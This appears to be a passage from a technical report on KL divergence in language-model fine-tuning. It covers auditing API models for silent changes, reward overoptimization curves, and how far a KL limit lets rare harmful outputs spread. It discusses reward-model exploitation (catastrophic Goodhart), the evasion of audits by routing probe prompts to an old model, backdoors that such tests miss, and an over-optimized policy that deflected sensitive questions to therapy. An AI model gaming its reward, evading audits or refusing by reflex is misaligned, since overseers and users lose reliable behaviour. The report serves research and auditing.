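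This test cannot detect changes that don't affect the scores. Richter and colleagues add that it is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, hidden behaviors that only a particular trigger activates. In the previous section's example, fine-tuning changed the answer to one question in a thousand. If the new answer scored 1 and every other answer scored 0, getting the required five appearances would take 5,000 random prompts on average.

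### Log probabilities

Some APIs return each token with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at that position. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, offered this option.

In one auditing method, the auditor sends the letter "x" as the prompt and asks for one token of output. After ten calls, the auditor averages the log probability of each candidate token and compares the averages with those from ten earlier calls. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. The auditor then runs a permutation test, shuffling the 20 calls between the two groups many times to see how large a difference arises by chance.

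Log probabilities can reveal small changes that would take many sampled outputs to detect. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of one token from 50% to 51% and lowers that of the only alternative to 49%. The KL is 0.0002 nats, so an ideal tester who reads only the chosen token needs at least 23,000 outputs on average for a false alarm rate of 1%. The first token's log probability rises from −0.693 to −0.673. If repeated calls vary by much less than 0.02, a tester who can read log probabilities needs only one call before the change and one after.

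KL limits only what an observer can learn from the text, or from scores calculated from it, for the same prompts and sampling settings. This limit does not apply to an observer who sees the probabilities. If a server always returned exactly the same log probabilities for the same prompt, any difference would reveal a change immediately, even at a KL of a millionth of a nat.

Chauvin and colleagues compared methods on 290 altered versions of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some versions were trained further, from one step on a single example up to 512 steps, and others had weights removed or noise added to their weights. The researchers scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

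| Method | What the auditor collects | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Answers to 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token responses to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices and one call per prompt every hour, so a new set of ten calls every hour would cost ten times as much. The log-probability test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All the methods had more trouble detecting low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step.

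The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They had no independent record of what had happened, so they counted only large, abrupt shifts. Of the four providers they contacted about earlier suspicions, two did not reply and two declined to share details. A provider could evade the test by recognizing the prompt "x" and sending it to the old model.

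### Prompts that nearly tie

An auditor who sees only text can recover much of this sensitivity by choosing the right prompts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the response.

The method relies on temperature, a sampling setting that many APIs let users choose. A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit. Software divides the logits by the temperature T, exponentiates the results and rescales them to sum to one. At T = 1, this gives the model's ordinary probabilities. As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one, unless another token ties with it.

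For a small change to the weights, the paper shows that the best test depends on a single signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The paper writes it with matrices, but it amounts to

SNR² = (variance of the logit changes) / T²

Here the logit changes are the rates at which each token's logit responds to the change in weights, and the variance is over tokens drawn from the model. If the weight change has size ε, the KL of one output is approximately ε² × SNR²/2, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio is therefore another form of the KL used in this report, calculated for one prompt at one temperature.

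Lowering T increases the ratio through the division by T², but it also makes the output more predictable, which reduces the variance. If one token is the most likely, the variance shrinks much faster than 1/T² grows, and the ratio falls to zero. If two tokens tie for most likely, each keeps a probability of one half, so the variance stays the same and the ratio grows without limit.

Suppose a model has only two likely tokens and fine-tuning raises the logit of one by 0.01. The next table compares a prompt where the two logits were equal with a prompt where that token's logit was already higher by 1. The minimum numbers of outputs assume a false alarm rate of 1%.

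| Temperature | KL, tied (nats) | Minimum average outputs, tied | KL, lead of 1 (nats) | Minimum average outputs, lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000125 | 370,000 | 0.00001 | 470,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0012 | 3,700 | 0.0000002 | 22 million |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 42 | 10^−44 | 5 × 10^44 |

At T = 1, the choice of prompt hardly matters. At T = 0.01, the same tiny change takes about 42 outputs to detect on the tied prompt and is undetectable on the other. As T falls further, the KL for the tied prompt levels off at log 2, or 0.69 nats, because the fine-tuned model always picks one of two options that the base model picks equally often. Detection then takes at least about seven outputs.

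A developer who measures KL at T = 1 on typical prompts would report about 0.00001 nats in both cases. That average does not limit what an auditor can detect with other prompts and another temperature.

Ties for the most likely next token are easy to find. The auditor sends random one-token prompts three times each at T = 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Rounding and small variations between calls create these ties, which should otherwise almost never occur. With up to 2,000 prompts, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found at least one tie on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints.

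The auditor first samples each border input 50 times to establish a baseline. Each later check samples five of these inputs three times each and measures how far the mix of answers has moved. Three samples from a single input would be unreliable, because an input with two equally likely answers gives the same answer all three times a quarter of the time. The probability of this happening on all five inputs is about 0.1%.

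In tests on nine models, the border-input method reached an AUC of 0.9 with a full check every hour, at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 at the same cost, even with its temperature also set to zero. The border-input method still reached 0.87 when detecting a single step of fine-tuning.

Over 23 days of daily checks on 53 commercial endpoints, the method flagged eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog about redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

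The auditor has to find the ties before the model changes. A tie on one model is almost no evidence of whether a different model will tie on the same prompt, so an auditor who never had access to the original model can't use this method to check a fine-tuned one.

### Numerical noise

The same weights can produce slightly different probabilities from one call to the next, because computers round numbers and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounded result. In BF16, a common format for training language models, the next number after 1 that can be stored is about 1.008. In FP16, which also uses 16 bits, it is about 1.001.

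Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, which attributes most of the variation at commercial endpoints to changing server load. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size affects how the software carries out the calculation. A user's log probabilities can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

This variation sets a noise floor for every test of drift. Yang and colleagues measured its size by running the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model both over a whole text at once and one token at a time. They also measured the KL between the original model and quantized copies. In the next table, the last column gives the minimum average number of tokens an ideal test needs at a false alarm rate of 1%. The last two rows show a KL target of 6 nats for comparison.

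| Comparison | KL (nats per token) | Minimum average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, FP32 | 8 × 10^−11 | 57 billion |
| Same weights, FP16 | 0.000018 | 260,000 |
| Same weights, BF16 | 0.0011 | 4,200 |
| 8-bit copies | 0.0004–0.002 | 2,600–10,000 |
| 4-bit copies | 0.10–0.16 | 29–45 |
| 3-bit copy | 0.99 | 5 |
| 6 nats over 24 tokens | 0.25 | 18 |
| 6 nats over 6,504 tokens | 0.0009 | 5,000 |

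The measurements cover one small model and use existing text instead of the model's own responses, so they give only a rough sense of scale. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 6 nats for 24 tokens is over 200 times the BF16 noise and larger per token than the effect of 4-bit quantization. A text-only test that detects 4-bit models might well detect drift that large, unless a few rare responses account for most of the KL.

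For long responses, though, a target of 6 nats allows less drift per token than the BF16 noise. The reasoning model in the previous section averages 6,504 tokens per response, and at that length the noise would add up to about 7 nats.

Part of the mismatch between the programs that generate responses and those that train on them is numerical noise. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that the gap between the two programs' probabilities for a whole response grew with its length. Switching from BF16 to FP16 made the gap about 24 times smaller. If a log takes the fine-tuned policy's probabilities from one program and the base policy's from the other, part of the reported KL may be this noise.

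Developers can separate the two effects by calculating a third log probability, using the training program with the weights that generated the response, as Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) do in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. The difference between the two programs at those weights is numerical, and the rest of the gap comes from weight updates since then. In their experiments, the numerical part stayed roughly constant during training, while the part from weight updates grew.

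The code that calculates the KL can add errors when the models are very close. With FP16 inputs, PyTorch's standard function gave a negative KL, which is mathematically impossible, for 30% of the tokens of one 8-bit copy, and it understated the average by 19%. With FP32 inputs, the average was accurate.

An average may also not show which words a numerical change affects most. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a model with its 3-bit copy on mathematics problems. The two differed most around words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and the copy used these words more often. An auditor who counted them might notice the change sooner than one who compared whole responses.

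Log-probability tracking can work with repeated calls because random noise between calls averages out. Averaging does not remove a lasting difference, such as new software or a different type of chip, so a sensitive test will flag it even if the weights are the same. Auditors have to decide whether that counts as a change. Chauvin and colleagues say it does, because any systematic shift can affect users. Gao, Liang and Guestrin accepted 16-bit versions of the published weights as equivalent to the 32-bit ones.

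The noise floor can also be removed. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a reinforcement learning run in which the generating and training programs produced results identical to the last bit. If an API worked this way and reported log probabilities, a change in a single digit would mean that the weights or the software had changed.

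## Reading reward curves plotted against KL

Researchers who study reward models often plot reward against KL. The score that training optimizes usually keeps rising with KL, while the quality that people actually want rises, levels off and then falls. Most of the evidence suggests that quality falls where the reward model stops being accurate. It is against the idea that the fall begins where drift from the base model becomes easy to detect, which might be expected because KL is also the average evidence per response that the text came from the tuned model.

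### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues drew the graphs that most later ones follow. Measuring quality at every point on a curve would take a great many human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its score is the gold reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they marked the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these preferences. A smaller model's score is the proxy reward. They optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded both rewards throughout. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment that tested its effect.

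The gold scores have an average of zero and a variance of one on the base policy's responses. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the base policy's average.

One pool of responses is enough for a whole best-of-n curve. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) sets out the calculation for pools of 256. Sort the N responses in the pool by proxy reward, from worst to best, and imagine drawing n of them at random. The response at rank i wins if the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 responses below it, which has probability

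C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In a pool of four with n = 2, the probabilities from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Weighting the gold rewards by these probabilities gives the average gold reward for that n.

Reward curves for single questions are much noisier than the averaged curves. Gao and colleagues asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and ranked the answers with a 12-million-parameter proxy. At n = 10, the top-ranked answer was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it was an answer about tornadoes, with a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", so it, like the proxy, is an imperfect substitute for human judgment.

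### Two fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold reward. With d = √KL, they are

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

In these formulas, α and β are constants fitted to the data, not the false alarm rate and the KL coefficient. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, so the curve between those points is a prediction. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near zero, where its slope is infinite. The alternatives the researchers tried either extrapolated worse or needed another constant.

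Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), or KL = α²/(4β²)

and its height is α²/(4β). A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is its position. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), or KL = exp(2α/β − 2)

and its height is β exp(α/β − 1).

If we measure KL and reward relative to their values at the peak, the constants cancel and each method has a single curve:

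| KL relative to the peak | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

The peaks are broad, so a developer who stops at half the KL at which reward peaks still gets more than 90% of the available gain. The breadth also makes a peak's position hard to read from noisy data, even when its height is clear.

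For reinforcement learning, the position of the peak is also very sensitive to the constants. The peak is at 20 nats if α/β is 2.5 and at 55 if α/β is 3. Gao and colleagues could use the same α for proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies allow more KL before the gold reward starts to fall.

### Why the axis has a square-root scale

In the Gaussian case from earlier sections, the optimal policy's average reward is √(2·KL) standard deviations above the base policy's, so plotting reward against √KL gives a straight line. The gain is 1.4 standard deviations at 1 nat, 3.5 at 6 nats and 4.5 at 10 nats, so each further nat adds less than the one before.

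A similar limit holds for any policy, regardless of training method, if the base policy's rewards are sub-Gaussian. Rewards are sub-Gaussian if, for some σ and every number t, the average of exp(t(r − μ)) under ρ is at most exp(t²σ²/2), where μ is the average reward. Roughly, this means very high and very low rewards are no more common than under a bell curve.

The proof starts from the identity for the KL-penalized reward in the section on setting KL targets. One term in it is never positive, and dropping that term gives, for any positive t,

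t × gain ≤ KL + log(average of exp(t(r − μ)) under ρ)

Replacing the last term with its limit and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2·KL).

Mroueh emphasizes that no algorithm can beat this limit unless the base policy has fatter reward tails, which make very high rewards less rare. Best-of-n comes close to the limit. With Gaussian rewards, the best of 16 responses averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, against a limit of 1.92 at the same KL. The best of 1,000 averages 3.24, against a limit of 3.44.

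The limit follows from a known inequality in probability theory, which Mroueh applied to language models in 2024. Bai, Jones and colleagues had already plotted reward-model scores during training against √KL in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and found the relationship roughly linear. They explained this by supposing that the policy had changed only a little. For small changes, reward grows in proportion to the change, while KL grows with its square. In the film example, moving 1 percentage point of probability from *bad* to *good* gives a KL of 0.00035 nats. Moving 2 points doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the KL, to 0.0014 nats.

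When the reward is Gaussian, the line stays straight at any KL, so a straight line does not show that a model has changed little. Bai and colleagues reported KLs typically below 100 nats, and most of that range is far above what a tester usually needs to recognize a model from a few responses. They guessed that the line might be an upper limit on reward, and Mroueh's result confirms that a limit of this shape exists for sub-Gaussian rewards.

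### The same KL buys different rewards

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL than best-of-n to raise the gold reward, and also far more before the reward falls again. Best-of-n selects from the base policy's responses, so its KL grows only with log n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, and without a KL penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

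Some of that KL does not increase the reward. If a model learns to start its answers with a particular word and the word doesn't affect the reward model's score, the KL rises but the reward stays the same. A tester can still use the word as evidence that an answer came from the fine-tuned model. This is partly why Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, measured how much reward is lost this way. They drew 10,000 responses per prompt from the base model and reweighted them by exp(reward / KL coefficient). Varying the coefficient gave an estimate of the highest possible reward at each KL. On a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-n was close to this limit at every KL they tested. PPO and GRPO were well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings.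 The comparison covers only small KLs, because reweighting 10,000 samples cannot give a KL above log 10,000, or 9.2 nats.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold-reward curves of the two methods look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward instead of KL, although reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and reaches a higher peak. Gold reward seems to depend more on how much a method has optimized the proxy than on how far the policy has moved.

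### Does reward fall once drift is detectable?

The KL at which a policy becomes detectable depends on how many responses the tester reads. For best-of-n, the tester's average error on one response falls to 5% at n = 47, or 2.9 nats. A Gaussian shift reaches the same error at 5.4 nats with one response, 0.54 with ten and 0.054 with a hundred. The idea can still be tested, whatever the number of responses. If gold reward falls because the drift has become detectable, changing the reward model should not move the peak unless it also changes how detectable the policy is at a given KL.

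In best-of-n sampling, when responses don't repeat, a tester who can compute each response's reward rank has the same error at a given n whatever the reward model. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* similarly notes that all reward models face the same limit on KL at a given n. Yet the peak in gold reward moves with the size of the proxy. A best-of-100 policy is equally detectable with a 3-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion-parameter one, but the gold reward may already be falling for the smaller proxy while still rising for the larger one.

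The difference between methods is also hard to explain if both peaks mark the point of detection, because each nat from reinforcement learning would then have to be much harder to detect than a nat from best-of-n. A policy that mostly copies its base can have a high KL and still be hard to recognize, but the reasoning model in the section on counting KL wrote "Wait" far more often than its base in a typical response.

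Two of Gao and colleagues' findings look more favorable. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold rewards at almost the same KL, even though the larger one started from a better score and gained less. Changing the KL penalty also did not change the gold reward at a given KL. A penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL, much as stopping the run early would have. But it raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold.

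Both findings suggest that, for one training method, KL helps predict when the gold reward will fall. But both experiments used the same proxy throughout, so they can't separate the effect of detectability from that of the proxy's accuracy. The first compared only two policy sizes, and the researchers caution that the second may depend heavily on training settings. Lambert says the opposite about the penalty, that a higher one reduces over-optimization at a given KL, though the policy may need more steps to reach that KL.

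Theory does connect detectability to the *proxy* reward. For the optimal KL-penalized policy, the log-likelihood ratio of a response is its reward divided by the KL coefficient, minus a constant. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that

gain in reward = coefficient × [KL(π‖ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)]

The sum in brackets is the difference between the average evidence from a response of π and the average evidence from a response of ρ. In the film example, it is 0.498 + 0.585 = 1.083 nats. The coefficient there is 1, so the average reward also rises by 1.083, from −0.585 to 0.498. For Gaussian rewards, the formula agrees exactly with the square-root rule, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues present it as disproving that rule. The formula applies to the reward being optimized and does not determine what happens to the gold reward.

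The gold reward has a weaker, one-way connection to detectability. If the proxy is never wrong by more than ε, its average error can differ between π and ρ by at most 2ε times the total variation distance, which also determines the best tester's average error. Mroueh uses this bound for best-of-n. At a KL of 0.01 nats, the total variation distance is at most 0.07, so the gain in gold reward can fall short of the gain in proxy reward by at most 0.14ε. Drift that is very hard to detect from one response therefore can't do much harm if the proxy's errors are bounded, though easily detected drift may also be harmless.

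### The peak as a failure of the proxy

The gain in gold reward is the gain in proxy reward minus the growth in the proxy's overestimate. Gold reward peaks where the overestimate starts to grow faster than the proxy reward, and the position of this peak depends on where the proxy goes wrong.

Suppose a proxy ranks responses perfectly except for a few bad ones, which it places above all others. The bad responses have only the average gold reward of the base policy, and the gold rewards of the rest are Gaussian. For small n, best-of-n mostly picks good responses. For large n, the n samples are likely to include a bad one, which best-of-n then picks. The next table shows where the gold reward peaks and how well the best tester does at that point.

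| Share of bad responses under ρ | n at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Average error on one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22 | 2.1 | 8.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 130 | 3.9 | 2.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 5.8 | 0.4% |

Making the bad responses 100 times rarer moves the peak from 2.1 to 5.8 nats and cuts the tester's error at the peak by a factor of about 20. Both the location of the peak and the detectability there depend on the proxy's flaw.

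Ordinary noise would not produce a peak. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise. The expected gold gain is then a fixed fraction of the proxy gain:

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of every proxy gain is real, however far the optimization goes. They link this steady loss to the α term of their curves. The downturn requires errors that get worse as the policy moves. For example, a reward model that has learned to favor longer answers may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They attribute the β term mostly to errors of this kind.

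Bai and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy directly. Their final reward model predicted human preferences correctly 74% of the time for responses from their base models, 70% for responses selected by best-of-n, and 67% for responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Part of the drop may occur because two good answers are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one. In another experiment, they split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of the models. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but later the model not used to train the policy gave it lower scores than the other did.

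In the same work, one policy was over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. Its harmlessness scores were at the extreme upper end of the reward model's data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the usual range. Earlier policies of this kind answered any remotely sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. No single threshold of drift explains both results, although the policy may have drifted further on sensitive prompts than on others.

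If the proxy is the problem, a better proxy should help at the same KL. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall with OPT models, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Combining three reward predictions narrowed the gap between proxy and gold. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had already found that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging many reward models removes the harm if their errors are independent and average to zero, but models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

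Collecting new preferences during training should also move the peak. Gao and colleagues calculate what would happen if developers trained a new reward model at each of k stages, assuming that d adds up across stages and that α and β stay the same. The gold reward becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k)

which peaks at k times the original d, or k² times the KL. Two stages would therefore quadruple the peak KL. The assumption about d holds exactly in the earlier Gaussian example of moving references, where the total KL went from 6 to 24 to 54 nats, because the square roots of these numbers are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction. Bai and colleagues did find that crowdworkers preferred a policy whose reward model had learned partly from newer responses to one trained on the same amount of older data.

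### Curves without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), need no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two others, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven KL coefficients. They then used GPT-4 to measure how often each model's summaries beat human-written ones.

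The win rate rose and fell with KL for all three methods, although the largest model showed little or no fall with IPO. Runs with a weak KL constraint often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form they had used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. A good fit to the logarithmic formula is therefore not a reliable sign of how a developer trained a model.

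Rafailov and colleagues trace the fall to responses that the preference data does not cover. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, so it can be just as low for a policy that puts almost all its probability on C as for one that splits it between A and B. The loss includes a KL coefficient, but this does not stop probability from moving to C.

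Model size matters more here than it did for Gao and colleagues. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KLs under the same settings and began to get worse almost immediately. This fits the proxy explanation, because in direct alignment the policy is also the reward model. Its implicit reward is the KL coefficient times the log-likelihood ratio, so changing the size of the policy changes the reward too.

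That implicit reward is a constant multiple of the log-likelihood ratio, which a tester would use as evidence to tell the two models apart. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the reward's variation response length explained. Length explained more in smaller models, and in models of any size with a small KL budget. An auditor of such a model could therefore recover part of the log-likelihood ratio by counting words, without access to either model's probabilities.

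The curves had a similar shape when the researchers replaced KL(π‖ρ) with an estimate of KL(ρ‖π), the direction that was the better guide to detectability in the earlier comparison of three policies near 6 nats. Reward therefore rises and falls whichever direction of KL is on the axis, but neither plot links the peak to any particular error rate.

### How much KL the preference data supports

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data led to higher gold rewards, but no clean rule for how the curves change with it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models were hardly better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a rule. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that, for Gaussian gold rewards,

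gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K part is the limit derived above. The other part follows from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. The data carries no information about any other response, so the best a policy can do is choose the best of those 2pM, and the highest of that many Gaussian rewards averages at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

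KL beyond log(1 + 2pM) therefore cannot raise the limit. If every response were relevant to every prompt, 300,000 comparisons would support at most 13.3 nats, and ten times as many would add 2.3 nats. The best procedure that Aouad and colleagues construct stops benefiting from more KL sooner, at log(p√(2M)), or about 6.7 nats in the same case. If only 1% of responses are relevant, the two figures fall to 8.7 and 2.0 nats. Because p is hard to measure for a real dataset, the formula is more useful for estimating how a KL budget should grow with data than for setting its size.

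To test the rule, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192, a KL of about 8 nats. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak rewards and a line in log M explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The square-root version had a clearer advantage with the larger proxies. It also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with the optimal KL-penalized policy, which they approximated by reweighting base responses.

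These fits describe the height of the peak, but the advice to let the KL budget grow with log M concerns its position, which the researchers did not fit. They also increased the amount of data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the benefit may come partly from a wider range of prompts. They did not train any policies with reinforcement learning, which generally needs more KL than best-of-n for the same reward.

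The result changes how a developer should read a peak on an older graph. Gao and colleagues' main curves all come from proxies trained on 90,000 comparisons, and the highest acceptable KL may be higher for a proxy trained on more data and lower for one trained on less. The amount of training data for the proxy does not change how many outputs a tester needs to recognize a given policy.

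## What a KL limit permits

Fine-tuning can make a rare harmful behavior far more common even if a tester who sees a single response can barely tell the model from its base. The total variation distance, which determines the best tester's average error, is also the most by which the probability of any behavior can change. At an average error of 45%, the distance is 0.1, so no behavior can become more than 10 percentage points more common, but a behavior can still go from one response in a million to one in ten.

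### How common a rare behavior can become

Suppose the base policy ρ shows some behavior, such as giving instructions for making a weapon, in a fraction p of its responses. The fine-tuned policy π shows it in a fraction a. By the data-processing inequality, a yes-or-no record of whether each response shows the behavior cannot have a higher KL than the full text. With K for the full KL, this means

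a log(a/p) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − p)) ≤ K

A simpler formula follows from splitting up the logarithms. The terms a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a) add up to at least −log 2, and −(1 − a) log(1 − p) is never negative. This leaves a log(1/p) − log 2 ≤ K, or

a ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/p)

If p is one in a million, log(1/p) is 13.8, and a KL of 6 nats permits the behavior in up to 48% of responses. The simple formula overestimates this maximum when the KL is small. At 0.1 nats it gives 5.7%, while the full inequality gives 1.2%, so the next table uses the full inequality.

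| KL (nats) | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in a million | Base rate 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 91% | 48% | 32% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 52% |

A policy can reach these limits by making the behavior more common and reducing the probability of every other response by the same factor. Making the behavior much rarer in the base model does little to lower the limit, because the limit depends on the logarithm of p.

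At 0.1 nats per response, a service that answers a million prompts a day could go from one dangerous response a day to 12,000. If the fine-tuned model π differs from the base model ρ only in this way, a tester who sees one response has an average error of at least 49.4%. A tester reading random responses from π would see the first dangerous one after about 84, on average. Harm adds up over everything the model writes, so a tester's failure to tell π from ρ is reassuring only about harm over as many responses as the tester saw.

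### Limiting the ratio instead of its logarithm

KL permits these increases because it averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so an enormous ratio on a few responses adds little to the KL. A quantilizer, which Taylor studied in 2016, limits the ratio itself. It ranks the base policy's responses by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. Each response in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, and the rest never appear. No behavior can therefore become more than 1/q times as common, and the average amount of any harm, measured or not, can grow by a factor of at most 1/q.

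Every response from a quantilizer has the same likelihood ratio, so its KL is log(1/q). At 6 nats, q is 1/403, and the one-in-a-million behavior can reach at most 0.04% of responses instead of 48%. Best-of-1,000 has about the same KL, and its likelihood ratio never exceeds 1,000, so the behavior can reach at most 0.1%.

With Gaussian rewards, this protection gives up little reward. The top 1/403 of responses average 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.46 for the best possible policy at 6 nats. However, a quantilizer helps only with behavior that is rare enough in the base policy. Something the base policy does once in 1,000 responses could reach 40% of the quantilizer's responses if the proxy ranks it highly.

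A tester who can rank responses by proxy reward could identify this quantilizer from one response with an average error of 0.1%. The policy at 0.1 nats is nearly undetectable from one response, but it can make a rare behavior 12,000 times as likely, compared with 403 times for the quantilizer.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

Whether training uses the freedom a KL limit leaves depends on the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. Its results depend on whether the rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Normally distributed rewards are light-tailed.

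They prove that if the base policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL as close to zero as one likes. To build it, choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. Then scale down all other responses in proportion. The high-scoring responses add at least about c to the average reward, since they score at least t and appear c/t of the time. The KL is roughly

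(c/t) × log[(c/t) / (base probability of a score above t)]

With heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL falls towards zero as t rises. The next table uses c = 10 to compare a heavy tail, where the base probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with an exponential tail, where it is e^−t.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t under π | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) |
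|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

In the second row, one response in 10,000 exploits the reward model, and the other 9,999 are unchanged. The average proxy reward rises by about 10 or more, but users gain nothing. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. They assume that true utility is light-tailed, so a KL near zero also keeps average utility near the base policy's.

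The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that proxy reward and KL are more likely to grow together when the KL penalty is fixed. They are more worried about setups that cap KL or use a controller to steer it to a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once KL reaches its limit, a policy can make its exploits more extreme only by making them rarer or by letting its ordinary responses get worse, and the second option loses less proxy reward. This is an informal argument from a toy model. Bounding the reward would rule out the problem, but it could also distort the goal. For example, clipping a trading program's rewards would remove its incentive to keep very large losses from growing.

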